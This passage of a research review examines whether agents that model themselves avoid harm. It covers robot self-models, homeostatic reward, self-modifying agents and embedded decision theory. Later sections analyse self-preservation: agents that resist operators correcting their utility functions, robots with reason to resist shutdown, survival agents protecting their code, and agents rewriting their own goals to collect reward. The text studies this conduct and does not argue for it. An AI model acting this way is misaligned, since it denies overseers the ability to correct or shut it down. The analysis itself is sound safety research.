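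The results only partly support this comparison. Episodes were longest at 0.60, not 0.25, and the difference between the two is smaller than the variation between runs. No setting produced useful caution, since the average reward from the goal was at most 0.001, compared with 0.77 for a method that starts from a known good policy. The experiment does show that a few dozen examples can postpone death somewhat in a world where the agent learns nothing from dying.

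In the last row, a network that judges single images always gave some penalty, even in safe places, and the agent with this network died in about half the usual time. A penalty that never stops creates termination bias. Lipton and colleagues' method could fail in the same way. If the fear model output 0.5 everywhere, each step would add a penalty of half of λ, and ending the episode, which adds λ once, would soon give the smaller total penalty.

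### Asking someone who knows

An agent can also learn from others by letting them choose its actions. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that never explores by itself. It sometimes hands control to a mentor, more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it hands over control tends to 0.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, treat the payoff in each round as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiply the payoffs to get the overall probability of avoiding it. They prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help or face near-certain catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy is of a kind the agent can learn, the agent can come to do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less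 and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same measure for irreparable errors.

These agents avoid what the mentor avoids without needing to predict their own death. The mentor may not be predicting its own death either. Cohen and colleagues point out that people often avoid a dangerous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise it as dangerous if they saw it. A language model can likewise learn avoidance from what people have written about death.

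### From a dropped cup to a broken arm

Generalising from lesser damage is the most natural way for a robot that must not break to learn about serious harm, but it is also the least tested. The closest evidence is about failed tasks. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took successful recordings of robot arms and altered the actions by increasing amounts, for example by loosening the grip. They then carried out the altered actions to see which failed, and trained world models on the results.

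The models got better at telling success from failure in two sets of tasks that had supplied no altered recordings. Their scores rose from 0.52 to 0.63 and from 0.47 to 0.59, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. In a third set, the score stayed at about 0.49. Models trained without one type of failure gave uneven results on that type. On a real robot arm, lessons from handling a cup did not clearly carry over to a cube. If a model can't reliably use what it learned from a dropped cup to predict a dropped cube, there is little reason to trust its prediction of a broken arm.

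An agent can avoid some harms it has never experienced by being cautious about unfamiliar states. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a filter that counts an imagined state as a failure when the world model's predictions about it are too uncertain. A robot with this filter can avoid hazards that are absent from its data, but it can also avoid unfamiliar situations that are harmless.

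### False safety and false danger

A world model produces false safety when it predicts that the agent will survive a fatal action, and false danger when it predicts harm from a safe one. An agent with only one life may correct neither error, because acting on false safety kills it and false danger keeps it from trying the safe action. Resets let an agent learn from false safety, but false danger can persist because the agent still avoids the action.

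False safety is common in models trained mostly on successes. Before the extra training, Xu and colleagues' robot world model predicted success for about 80% of actions that in fact failed. They explain that this can happen because a model can ignore the action and still fit its recordings perfectly if they contain only one action for each situation. In *MiraBench* (2026), a model was given an instruction saying that a robot fails to lift a milk carton, but it generated a video of the robot lifting it. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) found that existing world models predict the outcome of failed grasps barely better than simply assuming that nothing moves. Training on 62,000 simulated grasps, many of them failures, improved predictions of real failures too.

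Such training can also make a model predict danger where there is none. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the share of failing actions that the model mistook for successes fell to between 30% and 43%, while the share of successful actions that it mistook for failures rose from 31% to 38%. On one set of long tasks, the model predicted failure for nearly everything, including 99% of the successes. It therefore almost never mistook a failure for a success, and would score very well on a test that counted only missed failures.

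A world model can also be wrong while its measured uncertainty stays low. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a simulated car's world model on an ordinary surface, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The uncertainty measure used to treat unfamiliar states as failures stayed low, and the car hit an obstacle. Their own method compares each prediction with what the car observes next. As the errors grow, the method guards against the worst case over a wider range of possible states, and it steered the car away in time. This works because the slippery zone causes prediction errors before the crash. If the crash were the first sign of a hazard, there would be no earlier error to measure.

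An agent can treat safe actions as dangerous even when every label is correct. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, study filters that check a planned action using the world model's compressed code for the current scene. If the code leaves out where an obstacle stands, a safe scene and a deadly one can look identical, so a filter that refuses every deadly action must also refuse the safe one. They group similar codes and actions into cells and prove that if such a filter makes one decision per cell, it must refuse every safe action that shares a cell with an unsafe one. If 30 of 100 recorded safe actions share a cell with an unsafe one, the filter refuses at least 30% of the recorded safe actions.

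In a navigation task, Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of using the safety labels. A separate encoder, trained only on the labels, blocked the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. This encoder can recover details missing from the world model's representation, but it can't detect an obstacle that never appeared in the camera images.

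## Robots that model their own bodies, and agents rewarded for their bodily condition

Mootz and colleagues' filters needed labels to separate safe actions from deadly ones. Other robots learn models of their own bodies without danger labels, by moving and recording what happens. These robots are a good place to look for evidence for the strong hypothesis because several of them can detect that one of their parts has changed.

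### Robots that detect damage

In 2006, engineers at Cornell University built a four-legged robot that worked out the shape of its own body. It had eight motorised joints and could sense how far its body tilted, but it had no description of how its parts fitted together. It learned in a loop:

1. The robot moved its joints at random and recorded how its body tilted.
2. A program searched for 15 simulated bodies that would have tilted in the same way.
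3. The program looked for the movement on which these simulated bodies disagreed most, and the robot carried it out.
4. After 16 rounds, the program took the most accurate simulated body and used it to find a way of walking forward.

The engineers then removed part of a leg. The robot ran the loop again, found that one leg was shorter, and worked out a new gait. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, point out that this robot modelled only itself, not its surroundings.

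In the later version of the Robotic World Model, disagreement between predictors counts against a movement. The Cornell robot instead chose the movements with the most disagreement, because they gave the most information about its body. If an unfamiliar movement could have snapped a leg, this rule might have made the robot more likely to try it. Both robots compare several predictions of their own movement, but their designers decided whether disagreement would count for or against a movement.

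Later robots learn their self-models with neural networks. *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019) describes a robot arm that Robert Kwiatkowski and Hod Lipson trained at Columbia University. The arm made about 1,000 random movements, from which a network learned to predict its position to within about four centimetres. Using only these predictions, the arm completed a pick-and-place task in 44% of attempts. When it could also use feedback to correct its position along the way, it always succeeded. Kwiatkowski and Lipson then replaced one part of the arm with a deformed one. The arm detected the change, retrained its self-model and resumed the task with little loss of performance.

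Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, trained a self-model of a whole robot arm. Given the joint angles and a point in space, it predicts whether the arm occupies that point, with an error of about 1% of the workspace. It can therefore help locate damage as well as detect it. A motion planner could also use it to keep the arm clear of a table, but only if someone had programmed the planner to reject paths on which the arm and the table overlap.

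Two further studies show how a robot can detect damage with a camera. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023), an arm learns a model of its own shape from video. The researchers bent one of the arm's parts and retrained the model on between 10 and 10,000 new examples, after which its predictions matched the bent arm. The walking robot in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) uses two networks. One predicts from camera images and motor commands how the robot will move, and the other estimates from the images alone how it moved. A gap between their outputs is a sign of damage. After the researchers fitted the robot with a damaged hind leg, the first network learned from the second until their outputs matched again.

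None of these robots had a chance to avoid the damage, because the researchers bent, swapped or removed the parts themselves. The self-models would probably not have helped, because they predict position, shape and movement only for the body as it currently is. A rollout could show the arm passing through a table, but not the resulting bend. The model reflects the damage only after retraining, so the robot never has a prediction of harm that it could value negatively.

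The ability to recover may even weaken a robot's reason to avoid damage. Suppose an arm expects a return of 100 from future tasks, and an action carries a 10% risk of bending it. If a bent arm could never work again, the risk would lower the expected return by 10. If the arm could retrain and still get a return of 95, the risk would lower it by only 0.5. Boyuan Chen, who worked on the whole-arm model, has explained it by saying that robots "need to take care of themselves", as Columbia Engineering reports, but in these experiments they did so only by adjusting to damage after it happened.

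### A robot that simulates falling into a hole

Winfield and colleagues say an earlier robot was perhaps the first to use a self-model to anticipate unsafe actions and avoid them. Their own experiments show clearly where such avoidance comes from.

The experiment used small wheeled robots in an arena with a square virtual hole 60 centimetres wide. One robot, A, had a goal on the far side of the hole and a simulator of itself and its surroundings. Every half second, the simulator ran about 30 possible movements up to ten seconds ahead. A second robot, H, stood in for a person and could not sense the hole.

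To explain how A chooses, Winfield and colleagues give each predicted result a danger score, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal:

| A's action | Danger to A | Danger to the person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and to the left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and to the right | 4 | 4 | A bumps into the person |
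| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever A does, A picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action that is least dangerous for the person. In this case it goes ahead and to the right, which has a danger of 4 for A, although two other actions would have kept it completely safe. The simulator predicts the fall, but the designers gave the fall its danger score of 10 and wrote the rule that puts the person's safety before A's.

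With the real robots, Winfield and colleagues replaced the table by a formula. It gives higher scores to movements that bring A closer to its goal, penalises those that end in the hole, and strongly favours moving towards H when H is in danger. They ran three trials:

- A was alone, and its goal lay in such a position that the attraction of the goal would have drawn it straight into the hole. With the penalty, it went around the hole every time.
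- H headed for the hole. A left its route each time and drove into H's path, and H turned aside to avoid a collision.
- Two robots headed for the hole at once. In 33 runs, A rescued at least one of them about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time.

The first trial is the important one here. Without the penalty, A could have predicted its fall just as accurately and driven in anyway.

In the third trial, A sometimes tried to rescue both robots and reached neither, a failure Winfield (2014) calls "dithering" on his blog. A's rollouts covered what would happen if it drove to a chosen point, but not the chance that it would choose a different point half a second later.

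Winfield also writes that A appears to follow the first and third of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which require a robot to protect people and to protect itself when this doesn't conflict with its other duties. But A's designers chose to make it protect itself. According to an article on the website Robohub, the designers decide which predicted results count as bad, for example because they are unsafe, unethical or against the rules.

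Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, tested the effect of changing how a robot values outcomes but not how it predicts them. They put two humanoid robots in an arena with a right button and a wrong button. The first robot stood in for a person who didn't know which button was right. The second had this information and could go to either button, point to either button or do nothing. For each of these five actions, it predicted where both robots would end up and scored each robot's predicted position. The score was about 0.08 on the wrong button and close to 1 a metre away from it.

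Vanderelst and Winfield changed a single line of code, which combined the two scores into the value of an action:

| Value of an action | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| The person's score | Pointed to the right button if the person was heading for the wrong one |
| The robot's own score | Went to the right button itself and ignored the person |
| Minus the person's score | Pointed to the wrong button if the person was heading for the right one |

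The first version of the robot predicted what would happen to it after each action but gave those outcomes no weight when choosing what to do. This refutes the strong hypothesis for robots of this kind, though the result follows from the program's design, which keeps prediction and valuation in separate modules. A trained neural network may have no single line of code that an engineer could change to set how much weight it gives to what happens to it.

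### Reward from the state of the body

In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) describe agents whose reward comes from the condition of their own bodies. They propose this as a theory of how animals learn. It starts from *homeostasis*, the process by which living things keep internal variables such as temperature and blood sugar close to the levels they need. Each variable h has an ideal level h*, called its *set point*. The *drive* measures how far the body is from its set points:

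D = (Σ|h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The sum runs over all the variables, and n and m determine how strongly large deviations count. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1 to match several patterns in animal behaviour. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single variable is the square of its distance from the set point.

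The value of a meal depends on how hungry the agent is. Suppose the variable is energy and its set point is 10. An agent with an energy of 6 has a drive of 4² = 16. A meal that adds 3 brings its energy to 9 and its drive to 1, so the reward is 15. If the agent eats the same meal again, its energy rises to 12 and its drive to 4, so the reward is −3.

The agent can also act before it has a deficit. Suppose its energy is at 10 in the evening, and it predicts that a cold night will use up 4. It can have a snack worth 2 before the night or go without. In the morning, it can eat enough to get back to 10 in either case. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the two plans compare as follows:

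| Plan | Evening | Night | Morning | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snack | 10 to 12, reward −4 | 12 to 8, reward 0 | 8 to 10, reward 4 | −0.76 |
| No snack | Stays at 10, reward 0 | 10 to 6, reward −16 | 6 to 10, reward 16 | −1.44 |

The agent eats the snack even though it isn't hungry and the snack itself moves it away from its set point. If a severe deficit counts as harm, this is anticipatory aversion, and the negative value comes from the drive function.

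The preference depends on discounting. If γ were 1, both plans would return 0, because the morning meal would cancel everything the agent had lost. Without discounting, a plan that brings the agent close to death is as good as a safe one if both leave it in the same condition at the end. Keramati and Gutkin therefore conclude that an animal has to discount future rewards to stay healthy.

But acting ahead of a deficit doesn't require rollouts. Keramati and Gutkin apply their theory to an experiment in which researchers gave animals a distinctive cue each day and then injected them with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent learned the same response to the cue because that response had reduced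 its drive earlier. A model-free agent can prepare for the cold in this way without simulating it, and Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) note in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that most early studies of this kind used model-free agents.

Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) built an agent with a world model in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*. A neural network learns from experience how walking, sleeping and eating affect the agent's body, and the agent uses the network's predictions to choose its actions. Although the agent learns this self-model from nothing, the designers provide the drive function, which sets the value of its bodily condition.

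### Hunger as a warning

Keramati and Gutkin argue that animals, which cannot learn from their own deaths, might come to avoid fatal conditions they have never experienced by learning from states such as hunger. They simulated agents that could raise or lower a single internal variable by one unit at a time, starting 30 units away from the set point. Every step away from the set point brought a negative reward, so the agents learned to turn back. One agent made a million moves and never got more than 40 units away from the set point. Among 100,000 agents that made 1,500 moves each, the largest deviation was 61 units.

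This is a plausible answer to the problem of learning about fatal harm, but the simulation isn't a hard test of it. The agents could always move back, however far they had strayed. If a deviation of 60 had been fatal, at least one of them would have died. The small steps also made the test easier by giving the agents many mild warnings before anything extreme could happen.

The warning works only for harm that approaches gradually through a variable the agent can sense. An agent gets hungrier for a long time before it starves. But at the edge of a cliff, its energy and temperature are the same as anywhere else, so its drive gives no warning.

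### What an ending is worth to a hungry agent

Rewards in this theory can be negative, so an ending worth 0 might attract the agent, as in termination bias. This depends on the agent's condition when it dies.

An agent gets no more rewards after it dies. A living agent whose drive never changed would also get a reward of 0 at every step, so dying is worth exactly as much as staying forever in the condition in which the agent died. For an agent that starves, that condition is very bad. If its energy falls from 2 to 0, its drive rises from 64 to 100, and it gets a reward of −36 that it can never make up.

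An agent that dies suddenly at its set point dies in the best possible condition. The agent in the earlier example expects a return of −0.76 from its better plan for the night. If it walked off a cliff in the evening with its energy at 10, its return would be 0, so it should prefer the cliff. In the morning, with its energy at 6, it should avoid the same cliff because breakfast is worth 16, even though its world model could predict the fall equally well both times.

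The same reasoning applies to shutdown, if the designers count it as an ending worth 0. A robot with an empty battery would have a reason to resist being switched off, but only until it had recharged. Nobody seems to have tested this.

One of the theory's main results can also fail when the agent can die. Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises its discounted rewards also minimises its total discounted drive. Suppose an agent has an energy of 2 and can either stay there forever or starve to 0 and die at the next step. Staying brings a reward of 0 and dying brings −36, so an agent that maximises reward stays alive. But if it stays alive, its drive is 64 at every step, for a discounted total of 640 when γ is 0.9. If it dies, its drive is 100 once and then no longer counts. An agent that minimises its total drive would therefore choose to die. The two goals agree again only if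 the dead agent's drive of 100 counts forever, which brings the total to 1,000.

The published work mostly avoids the problem by leaving death out. Yoshida and colleagues state the result for paths that end at the set point, so it doesn't cover an agent that dies on the way. Laurencon and colleagues mentioned in 2021 that a variable outside its limits may kill the agent, but their formula adds up the drive over an infinite future. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues run a simulation that never ends. Early on, the agent's stores of both resources fall below zero, and it keeps exploring until it finds more.

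Yoshida and Man (2024), however, do end the episode in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*. In their simplest experiment, two agents each have an energy level that is either high or low. Only one, the Possessor, can act, either by eating or by passing food to the other, the Partner. If either agent's energy stays low for ten steps, the episode ends for both.

When the Possessor's reward depended only on its own energy, it rarely passed food to the Partner and the episodes stayed short, even when it could observe the Partner's energy. It could have prolonged its own episode by feeding the Partner, but it did not learn to do so.

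Yoshida and Man present this as a result about empathy, but it also fits the calculation above. Suppose low energy means a drive of 1 and γ is 0.99. Each time the Possessor's energy drops, it loses 1 unit of reward, and a meal at the next step restores only 0.99 after discounting. Continuing is therefore worth slightly less than 0. If the learning algorithm treats the end of the episode as worth 0, a well-fed Possessor gains nothing from a longer episode. This is only a possible explanation, since the experiment was not designed to test it.

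Yoshida and Man then added half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's own. The Possessor began to pass food, and the episodes became long. If it could also observe the Partner's energy, it passed food more selectively, when the Partner needed it. Only the change in the drive made the Possessor start helping.

### Proposals for vulnerable machines

In 2019, Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio had already proposed that engineers should build robots with needs of this kind. According to Laurencon and colleagues' summary, the robots' emotions and feelings would follow directly from their internal states. The robots would learn by acting in a varied environment and observing those states, without being prepared for every eventuality.

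Yoshida and Man call a body *vulnerable* if its condition affects the agent's ability to look after it. In one of their experiments, an agent whose energy falls too low can no longer move to fetch food and depends on its partner to bring some. For a planning agent, vulnerability makes small harms matter more, because a small loss of energy now can prevent the agent from avoiding a larger one later. But vulnerability only increases a penalty that the drive function already assigns.

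Yoshida and colleagues report that homeostatic agents have since learned from camera images, controlled simulated bodies with many joints, and worked on real robots. They also suggest an agent that models its internal state but not its surroundings, much as people can predict when they will be hungry without knowing where they will find food. Such an agent would be a good test of the weak hypothesis, because researchers could remove the self-model while leaving the drive function in place.

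In *Interoceptive machine framework*, Candia-Rivera (2026) reviews ways to give machines an equivalent of *interoception*, the sensing of one's own internal state. Candia-Rivera doubts that such machines would really care about anything, and calls their purpose and motivation "ultimately metaphorical". This is a serious objection to the claim that Man and Damasio's robots would have feelings, but a weaker one to the prediction that they would avoid harm, which doesn't depend on feelings.

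Candia-Rivera also suggests a practical design, in which a robot gets its ordinary reward for a task minus a cost for letting its internal variables leave their preferred ranges:

r = r_task − λc

Here c is the penalty, which is never negative, and λ is its weight. The review suggests that this penalty may prevent success at a task from making up for severe internal instability. With a fixed λ, it does so only if the weighted penalty can exceed any reward from the task. If overheating a motor carries a weighted penalty of 3 per step and the task reward is 5 per step, the robot will keep overheating the motor unless it predicts a larger loss later.

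The formula can also bring back termination bias. Suppose a worn joint subtracts 3 from the robot's reward at each step, the task adds only 1, and nobody repairs the joint. Continuing then yields −2 per step, or a discounted total of −20 with a γ of 0.9, while ending the episode yields 0. A penalty meant to keep the robot in good condition would give it a reason to end the episode once it could no longer recover.

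## Agents that predict their own decisions and the process that runs them

A robot can use a model of its body to predict how its knee will bend, but not what it will decide to do next. To include its later decisions in a rollout, it needs a self-model that predicts them. *Dual policy as self-model for planning* (Yoo, de la Torre and Yang, 2023) compares two ways to build one.

### A policy used as a self-model

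The agent has to reach a goal in a walled box while a predator chases it. An episode ends in success, death or a timeout. To plan a move, the agent samples four possible first moves and simulates up to four steps ahead. A world model predicts the next observation and reward, and the self-model supplies every move after the first.

The *shared* agent uses its ordinary policy as its self-model. The *dual* agent has a separate, smaller network that learns to predict the moves the agent has made. A third agent never plans.

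Yoo and colleagues also gave the agents reflexes that override the policy when the predator comes too close. One reflex makes the agent freeze and another makes it flee. The table shows how often each agent died in tests.

| Reflex | No planning | Shared agent | Dual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 12.3% | 12.5% |
| Freeze | 33.7% | 22.8% | 18.6% |
| Flee | 2.4% | 2.0% | 6.4% |

With the freezing reflex, the shared agent's rollouts show it running away when it will actually stand still. The dual agent's self-model learned from recorded moves, including the freezing, so the agent can plan to keep its distance. But with the fleeing reflex, the dual agent died three times as often as the shared one. Yoo and colleagues had expected no benefit there because fleeing is close to what the policy would do anyway, but that similarity doesn't explain why the dual agent did worse.

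The dual agent's advantage with the freezing reflex may come partly from wider exploration as well as better foresight. In a larger box without reflexes, it reached the goal in 49% of episodes and the shared agent in 18%, a difference Yoo and colleagues attribute to wider exploration.

Neither self-model has a term for harm. The dual agent's network learns to predict a move equally well whether it led to escape or death, and it copies its value estimates from the ordinary policy's value network. Death affects the plan through those estimates and the predicted rewards. Changing the self-model made the agent die more often in some cases and less often in others, although the effect of death on reward stayed the same.

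### Damage that a rollout leaves out

An agent's policy doesn't always determine what the agent does. A freezing reflex is a mild example, and damage to the agent's computer is a more serious one. A standard planner can't represent such damage because it is *dualistic*, meaning that the world it models doesn't include its policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI, the ideal agent that considers every computable environment, to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can change how the player thinks.

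*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) mentions a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. Suppose the rover earns 1 for each step of useful driving. A shortcut over the rock earns 3 for the next step, but the damaged computer then drives the rover in circles and it earns nothing more. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, earning 1 per step forever is worth 10.

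Even if a dualistic planner perfectly predicts the impact, including the broken circuit board, it still uses its intact policy to choose every later action in the rollout. It therefore values the shortcut at 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12 and the safe route at 10, so it takes the shortcut. An embedded planner predicts that the damaged computer will choose the later actions, so it values the shortcut at 3 and takes the safe route.

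The dualistic planner can represent shutdown only as an end to its observations, for example with a continue flag or AIXI's missing probability. It cannot directly represent a future in which the rover keeps moving but its usual policy is no longer in control. A designer can get around this by adding a state in which every command has the same effect, as if the wheels were disconnected from the computer. The planner can then correctly predict the effects of damage that the designer thought of or that appears in the training data. An embedded planner could in principle predict the effects of other damage too, from what it knows about its computer.

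The embedded rover's caution still comes from the reward for driving. If driving in circles also gave a reward of 1 per step, both planners would assign the shortcut a value of 12.

### Three ways to value a new goal

Everitt and colleagues study agents that can rewrite themselves. Each action has two parts: a move in the world and a choice of the policy or utility function the agent will use from the next step on. A *utility function* gives each history of actions and observations a score between 0 and 1, and an ordinary reward is a special case.

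In their example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. It gets rewards for legal moves and for winning. A bug in the interface also lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Suppose the agent expects to score 0.5 per move if it keeps playing. After typing the command, it would have no reason to prefer one move to another, and its play would score 0.1 per move by the original utility function. With γ at 0.9, a score of 0.5 per move is worth 5 in total, 0.1 is worth 1, and a constant 1 is worth 10. The value of the command depends on which utility function the agent uses to score the future and which policy it expects to follow.

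| Type of agent | Scores the future with | Expects moves from | Value with the command | Value without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new utility function | Either policy | 10 | 5 |
| Ignorant | The current utility function | The current policy | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The current utility function | The new policy | 1 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may change its goal or damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goal, because it predicts that its future self would play badly with a different one, and it judges that play by its current goal.

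Self-prediction matters because the realistic agent differs from the ignorant one only in whose moves it expects. But a hedonistic agent still rewrites its goal when it correctly predicts how its play will deteriorate, so self-prediction isn't enough. Everitt and colleagues also point out that an agent whose world model includes self-modification could still use the ignorant value function.

They prove in their main theorem that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will perform equally well by its original utility function in all the situations it actually reaches. A policy that did worse after some possible observation would lower the return the agent expects now, so the agent wouldn't choose it. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its program, and its utility function needs no penalty for self-modification.

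Hibbard (2012) had already proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent will not change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict improvement and the environment can't read or alter its program. Everitt and colleagues don't require a strict improvement, so their result also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options. Both results support Omohundro's claim that AI systems will try to preserve their goals, but only for agents that evaluate changes in the realistic way.

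These theorems cover changes the agent makes to itself, not changes made by its operators. But Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to resist if its designers try to correct a badly specified utility function. The chess example suggests why. If an operator's change would also reduce the agent's value from 5 to 1, the agent does better by preventing it, as long as doing so loses less than 4. But if the operator offered to fix a weakness in its play and raise its score to 0.6 per move, the agent would gain 1 by accepting. The agent has a reason to resist only changes that it expects to produce worse results by its current goal.

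### Programs that the world can rewrite

Orseau and Ring (2011) introduced the Simpleton Gambit, a test for agents that can modify themselves, in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent can get an extremely high reward, but only by making itself unable to take any further action except some default.

Suppose the chess agent expects a utility of 5 from playing on, and the gambit promises a score of 1 per step forever, which is worth 10. If a false promise would leave it with nothing, an agent that maximises utility accepts the gambit whenever it thinks the promise is more than 50% likely to be true. It accepts even though it predicts that it will permanently lose its ability to choose. This is a counterexample to the strong hypothesis that self-simulation alone makes an agent avoid harm to itself.

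In a companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau let the environment write to the agent's code as well as read it. This makes the agent mortal, in the sense that the environment can replace its program. The agent also has a *delusion box*, a device that lets it alter its own observations, including its reward.

They compare an ordinary reinforcement learning agent with a *survival agent*, whose utility is 1 while its original code is in place and 0 otherwise. In the case they analyse, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that always takes the same action and sets the delusion box to output 0. The reinforcement learning agent sets the box to give the highest reward, 1. It then receives this reward exactly as long as it keeps its code, so its best actions are the same as the survival agent's.

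This agent tries to survive even though nobody rewarded survival. But the result depends on what the simpleton does with the box. If the simpleton left the box at 1, the original agent would lose nothing by being replaced and would have no reason to prevent it. Ring and Orseau present their results as arguments rather than full proofs, though they expect real reinforcement learning agents to behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances".

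By contrast, they conclude that an agent whose goal is to gain knowledge has little use for the delusion box, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has made up. It still has to protect its code to keep learning, but keeping its code isn't enough to satisfy its goal. Its self-protection is instrumental, like that of Omohundro's chess robot.

The hedonistic chess agent could also turn into a survival agent after rewriting its goal. Everitt and colleagues call this the worst case, but say that such an agent might equally be indifferent to being shut down. They leave the exact conditions open, though the outcome presumably depends partly on whether the new utility function also assigns a score of 1 to futures in which the agent is off. If it does, the agent loses nothing by shutting down.

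### Small errors that grow

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that they always choose the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examine agents that fall slightly short. An *ε-optimiser* may choose an action whose value is up to ε below the best. If it can rewrite itself, the value it may have lost by step t, compared with an agent that can't, is at worst about

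min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

The second term is the most that any agent can earn from then on. If γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the worst-case loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 1.5 by step 500, and the maximum of 100 by step 918.

The loss can grow this much because discounting gives distant harm little weight. A modification that would ruin everything after step 918 reduces the value calculated at step 1 by less than 0.01, so an ε-optimiser may accept it. Heavier discounting makes this worse. With γ at 0.9, the agent's total discounted reward is at most 10. If it tolerates a loss of 0.001, the same proportion of the maximum as before, it could lose everything by step 89.

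Errors in the agent's knowledge don't grow in this way. If its utility function is wrong by up to ε, the worst-case loss is about 2ε/(1 − γ), or 2 in the first example, however long the agent runs. Errors in its beliefs or discount factor also cause limited losses, though the limits differ. Agents with these errors still choose perfectly by their own standards, so they don't adopt changes that they expect to make things worse.

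These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody corrects it. Still, an imperfect agent may not protect its goals as reliably as the theorem about realistic agents suggests. This is not very reassuring for its operators, because a goal that led the agent to accept shutdown could erode in the same way.

### Beliefs about whole universes

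The agents in these models know exactly what each change to their code will do. A more general agent would have to learn how its decisions are connected to the rest of the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an idealised agent that can learn this.

An ordinary Bayesian agent has a set of hypotheses about its environment. Each hypothesis gives a probability for the next percept once the agent has chosen an action. The agent of Meulemans and colleagues has hypotheses about *universes*, which give probabilities for its own actions as well. It weights the universes by how likely it thinks they are and combines their predictions. The result has two parts:

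- The self-model gives the probability of each next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- The environment model gives the probability of each next percept, given everything that has happened so far and the next action.

The agent updates the weights of the universes twice in each step, once after its own action and once after the percept. It can therefore learn about its environment from its own actions. Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that also predicts its own actions, learns only about its policy from its actions and only about its environment from its percepts.

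This affects how the agent chooses. In *evidential* decision theory, an agent prefers the action that would give it reason to expect the best outcome, whereas in *causal* decision theory it considers only what the action would cause. Meulemans and colleagues adopt an evidential rule, partly because it allows an agent to cooperate with copies of itself. In a game where each copy does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, causal reasoning leads both to betray. An evidential agent expects its copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues also point out that foundation models (large models trained on broad data) already predict actions and percepts together, and estimate the conditional probabilities that evidential choice requires.

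An evidential agent may avoid an action that does it no harm. Suppose an operator plans to switch off every robot with a certain fault. Robots with the fault take the left corridor 90% of the time and the others take it 10% of the time, although both corridors lead to the same place and the operator doesn't watch either. A robot starts out 50% sure that it has the fault. Staying on is worth 10 and being off is worth 0. The probability that it has the fault is 90% if it takes the left corridor and 10% if it takes the right, so an evidential robot values the left corridor at 1 and the right one at 9. A causal robot values both at 5 because its choice of corridor doesn't affect whether it is switched off.

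By the definition used so far, the evidential robot shows anticipatory aversion because it expects to be switched off if it goes left, but going right doesn't protect it. If the robot learned that it always goes right, with or without the fault, its choice would no longer be evidence of the fault and the aversion would disappear.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions about itself and its environment converge to the truth if its hypotheses include the actual universe, with the agent in it. This condition is hard to satisfy, because an ideal agent can easily be too complex for any of its own hypotheses to describe.

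### Where a simple version fails

The most direct way to make AIXI embedded is to have it treat its actions and percepts as one sequence and consider every program that could generate that sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent *joint AIXI* and show that it can fail to learn one of the simplest possible environments.

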